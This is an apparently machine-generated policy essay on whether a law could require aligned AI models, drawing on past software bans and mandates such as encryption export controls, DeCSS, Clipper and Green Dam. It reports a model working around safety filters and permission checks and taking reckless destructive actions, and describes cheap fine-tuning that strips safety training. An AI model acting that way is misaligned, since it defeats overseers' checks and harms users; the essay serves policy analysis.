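# Requiring aligned AI models by law: lessons from past attempts to control software

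## What a rule requiring aligned models has to control

A rule requiring aligned AI models would let people use a model only if it met a legal standard of behaviour. Roughly, the model would have to do what its developers and users legitimately intend and refuse seriously harmful tasks. Lawmakers have previously banned some programs and ordered people to install others, and many of those laws failed because anyone could copy a program for almost nothing and publish it where everyone could find it. An AI model is also software, though of an unusual kind, so this section starts with what a model consists of and who handles it between the laboratory and the user.

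### Weights, training and running

Programmers write out, line by line, what a spreadsheet program should do, but nobody writes a language model that way. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a file of weights that "encode what a trained model has learned" (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

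Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Post-training shapes how the model behaves and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It needs less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

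Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, means passing a question through its fixed weights to produce an answer. Each pass takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, and small models don't need a data centre. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. A regulator therefore faces a small number of very expensive training runs and an enormous number of inference runs that each cost little.

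Bengio and colleagues rank models by how much of them developers release, from models no outsider can access, through models people reach by an app or programming interface, to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may download. For a rule, the main dividing line is whether the developer has released the weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can read requests, refuse customers, change the filters quickly or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models when it received a US export order in June 2026 (the company gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can stop offering the file, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded,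 and the developer can't make the people who have them install a fix.

### Alignment as a regulator would meet it

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a community or society at large. This is too vague for a statute, though researchers can work with it. A reasonable working definition for a statute is that an aligned model reliably pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend and refuses seriously harmful tasks. An inspector still could not apply "reliably", "legitimately" and "seriously" until somebody defined each with a number or a list.

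Developers' reports on their own models show the problem with "reliably". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of one earlier Claude model, slightly worse than another's and better than the rest. It also reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic reported that the successor, Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse than one sibling model on overall misaligned behaviour and better than two others. The company's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. That rate is low, but a billion outputs could still include almost 100,000 such incidents. These results measure differences of degree, mostly against the company's other models, and don't establish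 where a legislator should draw the line between aligned and unaligned.

A second difficulty is that some of the controls on a model's behaviour lie outside its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, small programs that screen traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, requests for help building rival frontier models, and attempts at distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When a classifier flags something, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, which is offered to a small group of vetted partners, lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Whether the model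 refuses seriously harmful tasks therefore depends on which of the two products is being used, and an inspector who examined only the weights would have missed the difference.

When a provider publishes a model's weights, the filters and monitoring stay on its servers, and anyone who downloads the file gets only the behaviour that training put into it. That behaviour is also fragile. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to a hosted model through its provider's own fine-tuning service, so hosted models share the weakness, but a provider can at least inspect the examples a customer submits and close the account. Nobody can do that once the file is public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved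 technical problems in this area and describes research on safety tools for such models as limited. A regulator can therefore approve a hosted model as a whole service, filters included, but for an open-weight model it can approve only the file and has to consider what others may later do to it.

### Three kinds of rule

A law can forbid a particular program. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred the magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

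A government can also order people to use a particular program. In 2009, China's industry ministry told computer makers to supply a web filter called Green Dam with every new PC sold in the country.

A rule can also require every program of a certain kind to have some property, without naming any particular program. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for AI models from every country instead of a ban on Chinese models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graded version of this, which would let developers release a model more openly the better they have assessed its risks and demonstrated its safety.

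A rule that only aligned models may be deployed defines the permitted models by a property rather than by name, so the drafter need not keep a list up to date and can cover models that do not exist yet. But the rule also prohibits anyone from deploying a model that fails the alignment test and, presumably, one that has never taken it. The authorities would have to enforce that prohibition against individual copies of files, with all the difficulties that earlier software bans ran into. The set of models is also large and keeps changing. Hugging Face carried more than two million public models by 2025, according to a count that Gomes cites, and many of the newer ones are modified versions of older ones. Each modification could remove the alignment that the original had when it passed.

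### Where a rule can act

Several parties handle a model between training and use. Each is a possible enforcement point, meaning a party or object that a rule can act on.

| Enforcement point | Who or what it is | What a rule could demand there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the model | Tests before release, and no release of a model that fails |
| Host | The company that runs the model on its servers, either the developer itself or a cloud provider | Filters, monitoring, refusal to run models that fail |
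| Distributor | Sites that offer weights for download, such as Hugging Face | Removal of models that fail |
| Hardware | The chips a model runs on, and the firms that make and sell them | Limits on sales, or chips that can prove which software they are running |
| Deployer | A person or firm that puts the model to use in a product, a service or its own work | Use of approved models only, and liability for harm |
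| User | The person who gives the model a task | Penalties for running a forbidden model |

Few models pass through all six. A bank's customer-service chatbot built on a hosted model involves a developer, a host, the host's chips, the bank as deployer and the customer as user. A hobbyist who runs a model on a laptop deals with a distributor only while downloading the weights, and after that only the laptop's chip and the hobbyist are left. Governments can find developers and hosts most easily because they are few, large and publicly known, but the hobbyist's model has no host and its developer no longer controls it.

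Gomes sorts the available measures differently, into hardware, software, institutions and liability, and matches them against five threats, including the removal of safeguards and large-scale covert use. None of the four covers all five threats. Hardware measures can limit what people run but provide no accountability, and liability is effective against commercial firms but not against non-commercial misusers.

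### What free copying changes

Deleting nine out of ten copies of a file does not reduce the supply, because people can make as many more as they want from any remaining copy, using only a little bandwidth and disk space. By contrast, if the police seize nine out of ten smuggled rifles, most of the buyers go without, because somebody would have to manufacture each replacement. Almost the whole cost of a model is the fixed cost of development, which is hundreds of millions of dollars, and the marginal cost of one more copy is close to zero. Once the weights get out, anyone who obtains a copy gets the result of that spending for the price of a download.

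Containment therefore has to be nearly perfect. Suppose *k* people or firms each hold a copy and each has an independent chance *q* of leaking it. The chance that the file stays contained is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a thousand holders and a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is about 37%, so a leak is more likely than not even though each holder is very careful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether a developer keeps the weights on a few guarded servers or shares them widely. Guarding the weights appears to have worked so far. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers. Distillation partly gets around this security because it needs only a model's answers. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models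 on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading ones.

Copying a model is free, but running one takes chips and electricity, unlike a DVD-unlocking program, which works on any computer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) observed that hardware is costly to obtain or reproduce while software and research findings spread easily, and suggested research into secure chips and into licensing access through a central provider. But the hardware needed for a given level of ability gets cheaper. Gomes cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chips may therefore slow the spread of the newest and largest models for a while, but they limit access to any fixed level of ability less each year.

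Whether a rule requiring aligned models can work depends on which of the six points it can still act at once copies are free, and informed people disagree about the answer. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter defending open weights, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Gomes expects restriction without a supervised alternative to push use into places where nobody is watching. On the other side, a writer for Tech Policy Press points out that people who want a forbidden model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of those companies. This argument is persuasive for models too big to run at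 home, but much less so for small ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that developers lose control when they publish a model but that controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

The disagreement became urgent in 2026 because open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and it released the weights eleven days later. Sharma reports that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says that by then both the American and Chinese governments had signalled that they meant to restrict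 such models. If the gap stays under a year, abilities like those that Anthropic put behind classifiers in June 2026 could be available in a downloadable model by the middle of 2027.

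## Why bans on publishing and copying software failed

The best-known attempt to stop software from spreading is the US government's control of encryption exports in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000, almost nine years after a strong encryption program had reached foreign users. For much of that time, the controls kept encryption weak in most of the world's web browsers, although people still cite the episode as proof that no state can ban a program. Two later restrictions, one on programs that unlock films and one on tools for breaking into computers, failed for partly different reasons.

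### Encryption as a munition

US law lets the president control weapons exports by putting items on the Munitions List. A district court noted in *Bernstein v. U.S.* that in the early 1990s the list included all cryptographic systems and software, so sending an encryption program abroad required a licence from the State Department. The government wanted to protect its ability to spy on foreign targets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a senior official who feared that the spread of such products would help those targets keep information from US intelligence.

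In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. Other people posted it online, and it soon reached other countries. In 1993 federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges, and a conviction would not have removed the copies people already had.

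The rules also left a gap for printed code, so anyone willing to do some tedious scanning could export a program legally. In 1994 the State Department let a cryptography textbook leave the country but not a disk with the textbook's code on it. Later regulations kept the distinction, although officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. In 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and built a working program from it. The gap was probably unavoidable, because a ban on books would have been very hard to defend under the First Amendment.

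Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length output and have many uses besides secrecy. Bernstein wrote a program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption method in fewer than four printed pages of code. The State Department classified it as a munition, and Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the rules.

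A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in Bernstein's favour in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that there was no deadline once an application had gone to the president, and that applicants could not appeal to a court if they were refused. The ruling covered only source code, and the judges expressed no opinion on compiled programs, which a computer can run directly. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review might have survived.

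The ruling did not last. The government asked for a rehearing before more judges, and the court agreed and withdrew the opinion. Officials loosened the rules before the rehearing could take place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeal court then sent the case back to the lower court, and that Bernstein lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue.

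Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence but might need one for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court to be reconsidered under the new rules. No final judgment struck down the export controls. Both appeals concerned text that programmers read, so they don't settle whether a file of model weights counts as speech.

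Politicians did most of the loosening, in two steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Clinton (1996), in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the growing use of encryption for ordinary privacy and the importance of its market to the US economy. Exporters still needed licences, and Clinton's memorandum to officials provided for a return to the Munitions List if a new export statute proved too weak to maintain adequate controls. Sellers of other software could escape control by showing that foreigners already had an equivalent, but the accompanying Executive Order 13026 did not oblige officials to free an encryption product on that ground. The Federal Register (1996) notice tied the new rules to a plan for a worldwide key management system, in which a third party would keep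 spare keys for the police, an idea left over from the failed Clipper chip.

The second step came in January 2000, when the U.S. Department of Commerce let companies sell any encryption product to foreign firms and individuals without a licence (*Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000). Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, 2000). In October, officials extended the exemption for open source code to programs compiled from it (Federal Register, 2000). Some controls remained. Mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits got easier treatment only in June 2002, and only after a 30-day government review (Federal Register, 2002).

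### What the encryption controls achieved

The controls had little effect on PGP but a large effect on products that companies sold to millions of people. For much of the 1990s a company could get quick export approval for software with 40-bit keys, so 40 bits became the usual strength of "export-grade" encryption. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each further bit doubles the time needed to try them all, so the 128-bit keys in the American versions of web browsers would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) times as long to search as the 40-bit keys in the export versions. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit session of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. An intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster.

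The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, complained in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that international communications were still vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to comply with export limits on encryption. This is also good evidence that the policy was working, since its aim was to keep foreign communications readable. Many Americans ended up with weak encryption too, because the domestic version of a browser was harder to get than the international one.

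The weak modes stayed in web software long after the law stopped requiring them. When a browser connects to a server, the two first agree on a method of encryption, and in 2015 many servers still accepted the old export-grade methods. That March, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could alter the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Flawed browsers accepted the key, which the attacker could break in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same key for a long time. More than a third of the websites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

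Logjam, an attack announced two months later, did the same to Diffie–Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations on that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. A policy aimed at foreigners in the 1990s was still exposing ordinary web users, including Americans, 15 years after the government relaxed it.

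### DVDs and the program that unlocked them

Film studios hesitated to sell digital discs because any buyer could make perfect copies. In 1996 electronics and computer companies helped them develop the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on a DVD. Player manufacturers received the decryption keys under a licence that required them to keep the keys secret and build players that did not let people copy films. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans distributing tools designed mainly to get round such protections.

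So every licensed player contained the secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a software player for Windows and extracted its keys. Johansen used the keys to write DeCSS. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) cites evidence that he wanted to make a player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused.

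Eight studios then sued Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600*, and won at every stage. Corley obeyed the trial judge's order to take the program down but kept links to other sites that carried it, so the judge banned the links too. The Second Circuit agreed with the Bernstein panel that code can be speech, but it upheld the ban because the DMCA was aimed at what DeCSS does when somebody runs it. Unlike a recipe, which has no effect until a cook reads it, DeCSS unlocks a film with a click, even for a person who understands none of the code. The judges compared it to a skeleton key, which a legislature could restrict even if it had a slogan engraved on it.

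This complete victory in court removed the program from one magazine's website. The trial judge acknowledged that DeCSS was still widely available, and justified the injunction partly by the hope that it would deter others. In California, the organisation that licensed CSS sued people who had posted DeCSS, arguing that they had revealed a trade secret. An appeal court reversed an injunction in that case in 2004, because so many people already had the information that it was probably no longer a secret.

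The industry designed its next copy-protection system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), to recover from leaked keys. AACS was used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, and its licensing body could replace compromised keys on new discs. In February 2007 a member of an internet forum published a key that unlocked films already on sale. The key was only 16 bytes long, short enough to print on a T-shirt or sing. The licensing body sent takedown letters in April. On 1 May the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key, but users reposted it so often that Digg gave up that night. The licensing body had changed the key for discs due out in late May, but someone had posted the new one online by 23 May, about when the first of those discs reached the shops.

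### Intrusion software

The third restriction was an export control, not a ban on publication, and copying did little to defeat it. In December 2013 the 41 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which draw up common lists of exports to control, added tools for "intrusion software" in response to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They tried to keep the control narrow. They left intrusion software itself off the list and controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command it, along with the technology for developing it. Software already in the public domain stayed exempt.

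The problem was the definition of intrusion software. It covered, roughly, code that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes the device run instructions supplied from outside. That includes spyware, but also the demonstration code a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. Under the American draft, a researcher might have needed an export licence to send details of a flaw to a software maker in another country so that the maker could fix it.

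The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the 2013 controls in May 2015, but shelved the draft after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about moving the results across borders. In December 2017 the member states exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to security incidents, and the United States put revised controls into effect in 2022, about eight years late. The controls survived, but in a much narrower form. Their effect on spyware is less clear. Italy had adopted the 2013 controls but still gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence, which it withdrew only in 2016, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers.

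### The darknet argument, premise by premise

The general case against such bans comes from four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share files without permission, from swapping disks with friends to file-sharing networks. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
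2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast channels connect users to one another.

If all three hold, one successful extraction eventually supplies everyone who wants the object, however well the lock works for everybody else.

The first premise is hard to get around for the same reason that weights shared with many holders tend to leak. If only one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and the will to break a lock, someone among a million buyers will almost certainly break it, but the chance with 20 buyers is 0.02%. The premise therefore depends on wide distribution. Biddle and colleagues applied the term "widely distributed" to mass-market goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

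They also distinguished locks by what happens after the first break. If a person who breaks one copy learns nothing that helps with the next, the lock can still protect the rest. CSS lacked this protection, because one set of extracted keys opened DVDs in general. AACS was meant to improve on CSS, but each replacement key again went out on every new disc and lasted only until somebody found it. Nobody had to extract anything to copy PGP, because its author wanted people to have it.

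The second premise is true of enough people, though far from everyone. Measurements of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network with no central server, had found that a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, while many users downloaded files but shared none. A darknet can survive with only a few members who share files, but this makes it vulnerable because investigators can trace those members and studios can sue them. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to obey the law and police their own networks, so a ban may still restrain businesses even if ordinary people ignore it.

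Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the file and the year. Most home users in 2002 still had 56-kilobit-per-second modems. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte program takes about 14 seconds to download, and a full 4.7-gigabyte DVD takes nearly eight days. DeCSS could therefore spread immediately, but the films it unlocked could not. Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film when a rental cost a few dollars. Broadband removed the obstacle of slow downloads within a few years.

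People also have to be able to find the file, and the law had its clearest successes in making that harder. The first large music servers disappeared after copyright owners threatened the universities and companies that ran them. Napster, which kept the songs on its users' computers but the index on its own, shrank when courts made it block infringing songs from that index. The paper predicted that if the law closed every global index, people would go back to sharing among friends, with much larger disks than before, and popular files would still get around. But if those groups were isolated from one another, even weak copy protection would be highly effective.

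The argument shows that a determined person will be able to get a widely distributed file, but not that most people will bother. Biddle and colleagues therefore advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price, and suggested that unprotected music would probably earn more than protected music. Apple removed copy protection from its music downloads in 2009.

### Four causes, unevenly shared

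Accounts of these failed bans tend to conflate four causes: copies cost nothing, people publish from places where the ban has no force, the law protects publication, and many people want the software for lawful purposes.

| Restriction | Free copying | Publication abroad | Legal protection | Lawful demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Took PGP abroad | Gave buyers foreign alternatives | Protected printed code and put pressure on officials | Main cause of the relaxation |
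| DeCSS | Main cause | Put its author outside US law | Failed in *Corley* | Supplied the motive for writing it |
| AACS key | Main cause | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Intrusion software | Minor | Minor | Exempted public software from the start | Main cause of the revision |

PGP was abroad by 1991, but the main relaxation of encryption export controls came in 2000, so free copying cannot have been enough on its own. In between, banks, shops and their customers moved online and needed strong encryption for ordinary business, and American companies feared losing those customers to foreign suppliers. Clinton was already giving commercial reasons in 1996. The courts deserve some credit too. The White House announced the relaxation in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling, and may have wanted to avoid a worse defeat. That motive is a guess, whereas the business pressure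 is in the official documents.

The DeCSS case was nearly the reverse. American judges gave the studios everything they asked for, and the lawful users who wanted DeCSS, mostly owners of Linux computers, had little political weight. Johansen, a young programmer, was in Norway, where courts acquitted him twice in 2003, but the program would have spread just as well from the United States. The AACS key was a number, and people with no interest in copying films posted it simply because they had been told not to.

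The remedy depends on which of these problems a ban faces. If the problem is lawful demand, the drafter can write exemptions, as the Wassenaar states eventually did for security researchers, or make sure that people have a permitted product that does the job. Neither remedy helps much once a file that people want is on thousands of computers. A drafter who expects a file to spread that widely has to act before its release, or on something other than the file.

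### What the delay was worth

Some writers conclude from this kind of history that controls on AI software would fail too. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that controls on openly released models would be porous, and argues instead for assessing each model's risks before its developer decides how to release it. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that American agencies have imposed few for that reason. Under the export statute of 2018, before controlling an emerging technology, regulators are to weigh how far foreigners have developed it, how the control would affect its development at home, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. The encryption controls of 1996 would have done badly on at least the first two criteria.

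One argument for bans is that they can be worth having even if some people get around them. Biddle and colleagues thought that the darknet would survive, but they estimated that copy protection typically held for months to years. CSS went unbroken for more than two years after the first DVDs appeared, which was long enough to get a new business started, and DVD sales then grew enormously despite DeCSS. The studios might have done as well without CSS, though, so their success is weaker evidence for copy protection than it looks. The trial judge in the Corley case had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had helped anyone to pirate a film.

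The products that companies did not sell are better evidence. In 2009 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein in the 1990s, stopped RealNetworks from selling a simple program for copying DVDs to a computer's hard disk. People could still find DeCSS and its successors by searching online, but no large company could sell such a program in shops or install it on new computers, so people who weren't going to search did without.

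The threat of prosecution also discouraged individuals, often the wrong ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the computer scientist Edward Felten faced a threat of liability for planning to present research on music protection, and the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov faced criminal charges. Both worked under their own names, so they had more to fear than people who posted anonymously.

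Whether this kind of friction is enough depends on whose behaviour the ban is meant to change. The encryption controls made much routine foreign traffic easier to read for most of a decade. That must have been valuable to US intelligence, though no one can tell from the public record how valuable. The controls did much less against careful spies and criminals, who could use PGP from 1991.

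## Why orders to install particular software failed

Governments can usually get a required program onto new devices, because they only need to pressure a few manufacturers, but the owner of each device can then delete the program, disable it or use something else. One owner's disobedience doesn't affect anyone else's device, whereas a ban on a program can fail as soon as one copy becomes public. But if someone writes a removal tool, it can spread as easily as DeCSS did, because it is also software.

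### The Clipper chip

The US government's Clipper chip was the mildest of these schemes because nobody outside government had to buy it. The White House announced it in April 1993 as a way to give the public strong encryption that police could still decrypt with a wiretap order. Manufacturers would build the chip into telephones and other equipment.

Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes how the Clipper chip worked. The chip used Skipjack, a National Security Agency cipher with an 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which held a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted with a second key unique to the device. Two government agencies each held one part of the device key, so neither could listen in alone.

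Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the police a usable key. The access field contained the encrypted key, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip recalculated to check that the field was genuine. The receiving chip couldn't check the encrypted key itself because it didn't have the sender's device key. A random field would pass whenever its checksum matched, about once in 65,536 tries. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that a prototype device took about 42 minutes on average to find such a field. That was too slow for starting a phone call but fast enough for email or stored files.

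NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology met the government's basic design objective and was voluntary for private buyers. The reply had some merit, because anyone determined to hide a conversation could already encrypt it with another program before it reached the chip, so Blaze's trick added little to what a careful criminal could do. But if so, the chip was useful only against people who chose a phone with a government key and took no further precautions.

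Very few people chose a phone with the Clipper chip. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer, and by 1996 the government had moved on to other plans for spare keys. The flaw Blaze found was embarrassing, but fixing it with a longer checksum would not have given customers a reason to want the chip when PGP was free and the government had no key to it.

### Green Dam

In May 2009, China's industry ministry ordered computer makers to start supplying the Green Dam web filter by 1 July, either preinstalled or on a disc. The order did not require buyers to keep the filter, and officials said buyers could uninstall it.

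Green Dam's stated purpose was to protect children from harmful material, which many parents presumably wanted. But OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* found that the filter could also block political and religious content. Chinese volunteers tested it within days of the news of the order and, according to Global Voices, found that it ran only on Windows and had no effect in Firefox, so a teenager could get around it by downloading that browser.

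The program also endangered the people who obeyed. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) reported in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* that any website a Green Dam user visited could take control of the PC. The filter copied each web address into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so an attacker could write an overlong address that overwrote the program's instructions. The three University of Michigan researchers needed less than 12 hours of testing to find serious flaws. A week later they reported that a patched version was still vulnerable. The ministry's order would have put such a flaw on nearly every new PC in China, rather than just on the PCs of people who chose to install the program.

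On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order. In August the minister said that home and business buyers could choose whether to use the filter, but schools and internet cafés would still have to. *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, by Li, Chan and colleagues, attributes the retreat to intense international media attention. American trade officials had also complained, and many Chinese users had mocked the filter online. It is hard to say which mattered most. The plan collapsed before the ministry found out how many buyers would have kept the program.

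### Kazakhstan's root certificate

Kazakhstan's government had more power over users, because it could stop websites from working for people who disobeyed. On 17 July 2019, Kazakh internet providers sent text messages telling customers to install a root certificate from the government. A browser checks that a website is genuine by examining its certificate, a digital identity document that must be signed by an authority the browser trusts. Installing a root certificate adds another authority to the trusted list. The network could then intercept a connection to a site such as Facebook, present a forged certificate signed by the government, decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on. A browser with the root certificate would show no warning, while one without it would show one or refuse to connect.

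Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) measured the interception in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*. Their main figures are given here from a digest by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. Interception affected 7% of 6,736 servers when tested from North America and 24% when tested from inside the country, always on routes through the carrier Kazakhtelecom. Only 37 of 10,000 popular web domains triggered it, and Lantern counts 20 Google services and seven Facebook-related sites among them. The government had presented the certificate as a security measure, but the targets look much more like those of surveillance of private communication.

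The government stopped the interception on 7 August. Two weeks later Mozilla and Google blocked the certificate in Firefox and Chrome, so it no longer worked even for people who had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the browser makers blocked that one within two weeks. The government could pressure its citizens and internet providers, but it could not do the same to the few American organisations that could update nearly every browser in the country.

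The state continued to control the Kazakh internet after this episode. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, a 2024 study by a group that measures censorship, documents later interception and the blocking of news media, human rights sites and tools for evading censorship. A government that controls the network can block a site without anyone's help. To read the traffic unnoticed, though, it needs users to install something and browser makers to tolerate it.

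### The broadcast flag

The American broadcast flag failed in court before users had a chance to resist it. The flag was a digital code that marked a television programme as not for redistribution. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to make receivers that recognised the flag, starting with those made on or after 1 July 2005. Libraries and consumer groups sued. In *American Library Association v. FCC*, the appeal court noted that the flag affected a receiver only after the broadcast was complete. Congress had given the FCC power over transmissions, and the court held in May 2005 that this power did not extend to what a machine did afterwards. *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (Welborn, 2005) records that the court threw out the whole order.

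The rule might not have achieved much anyway. Stations would still have broadcast their programmes unencrypted, so older and home-made receivers could have ignored the flag. The rule only required manufacturers to build devices that would withstand ordinary users with ordinary tools. By the darknet paper's reasoning, a few people with old receivers could have supplied everyone else with copies. Congress never gave the FCC the power it lacked, and the agency deleted the rule in 2011.

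### Emission controls on diesel pickups

Diesel pickups are a better test of what owners do, because the mandate has been in force for years and owners have strong reasons to evade it. Modern diesel trucks have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that warns the driver or cuts the engine's power when they stop working. Repairs can cost thousands of dollars, so some owners remove the equipment and load a "delete tune", a program that stops the engine's computer from reacting to the missing parts. Many also get more power or better fuel economy.

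Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not inspect millions of trucks, so they used sales of products that remove emission controls to estimate how many trucks no longer had them. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) combined evidence from civil investigations of companies that sold such products. It concluded that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of those that originally had them. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) notes that the investigations took about five years and that this was apparently the first attempt in any country to measure the problem. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out sellers that the agency had not investigated, although some buyers may never have used what they bought.

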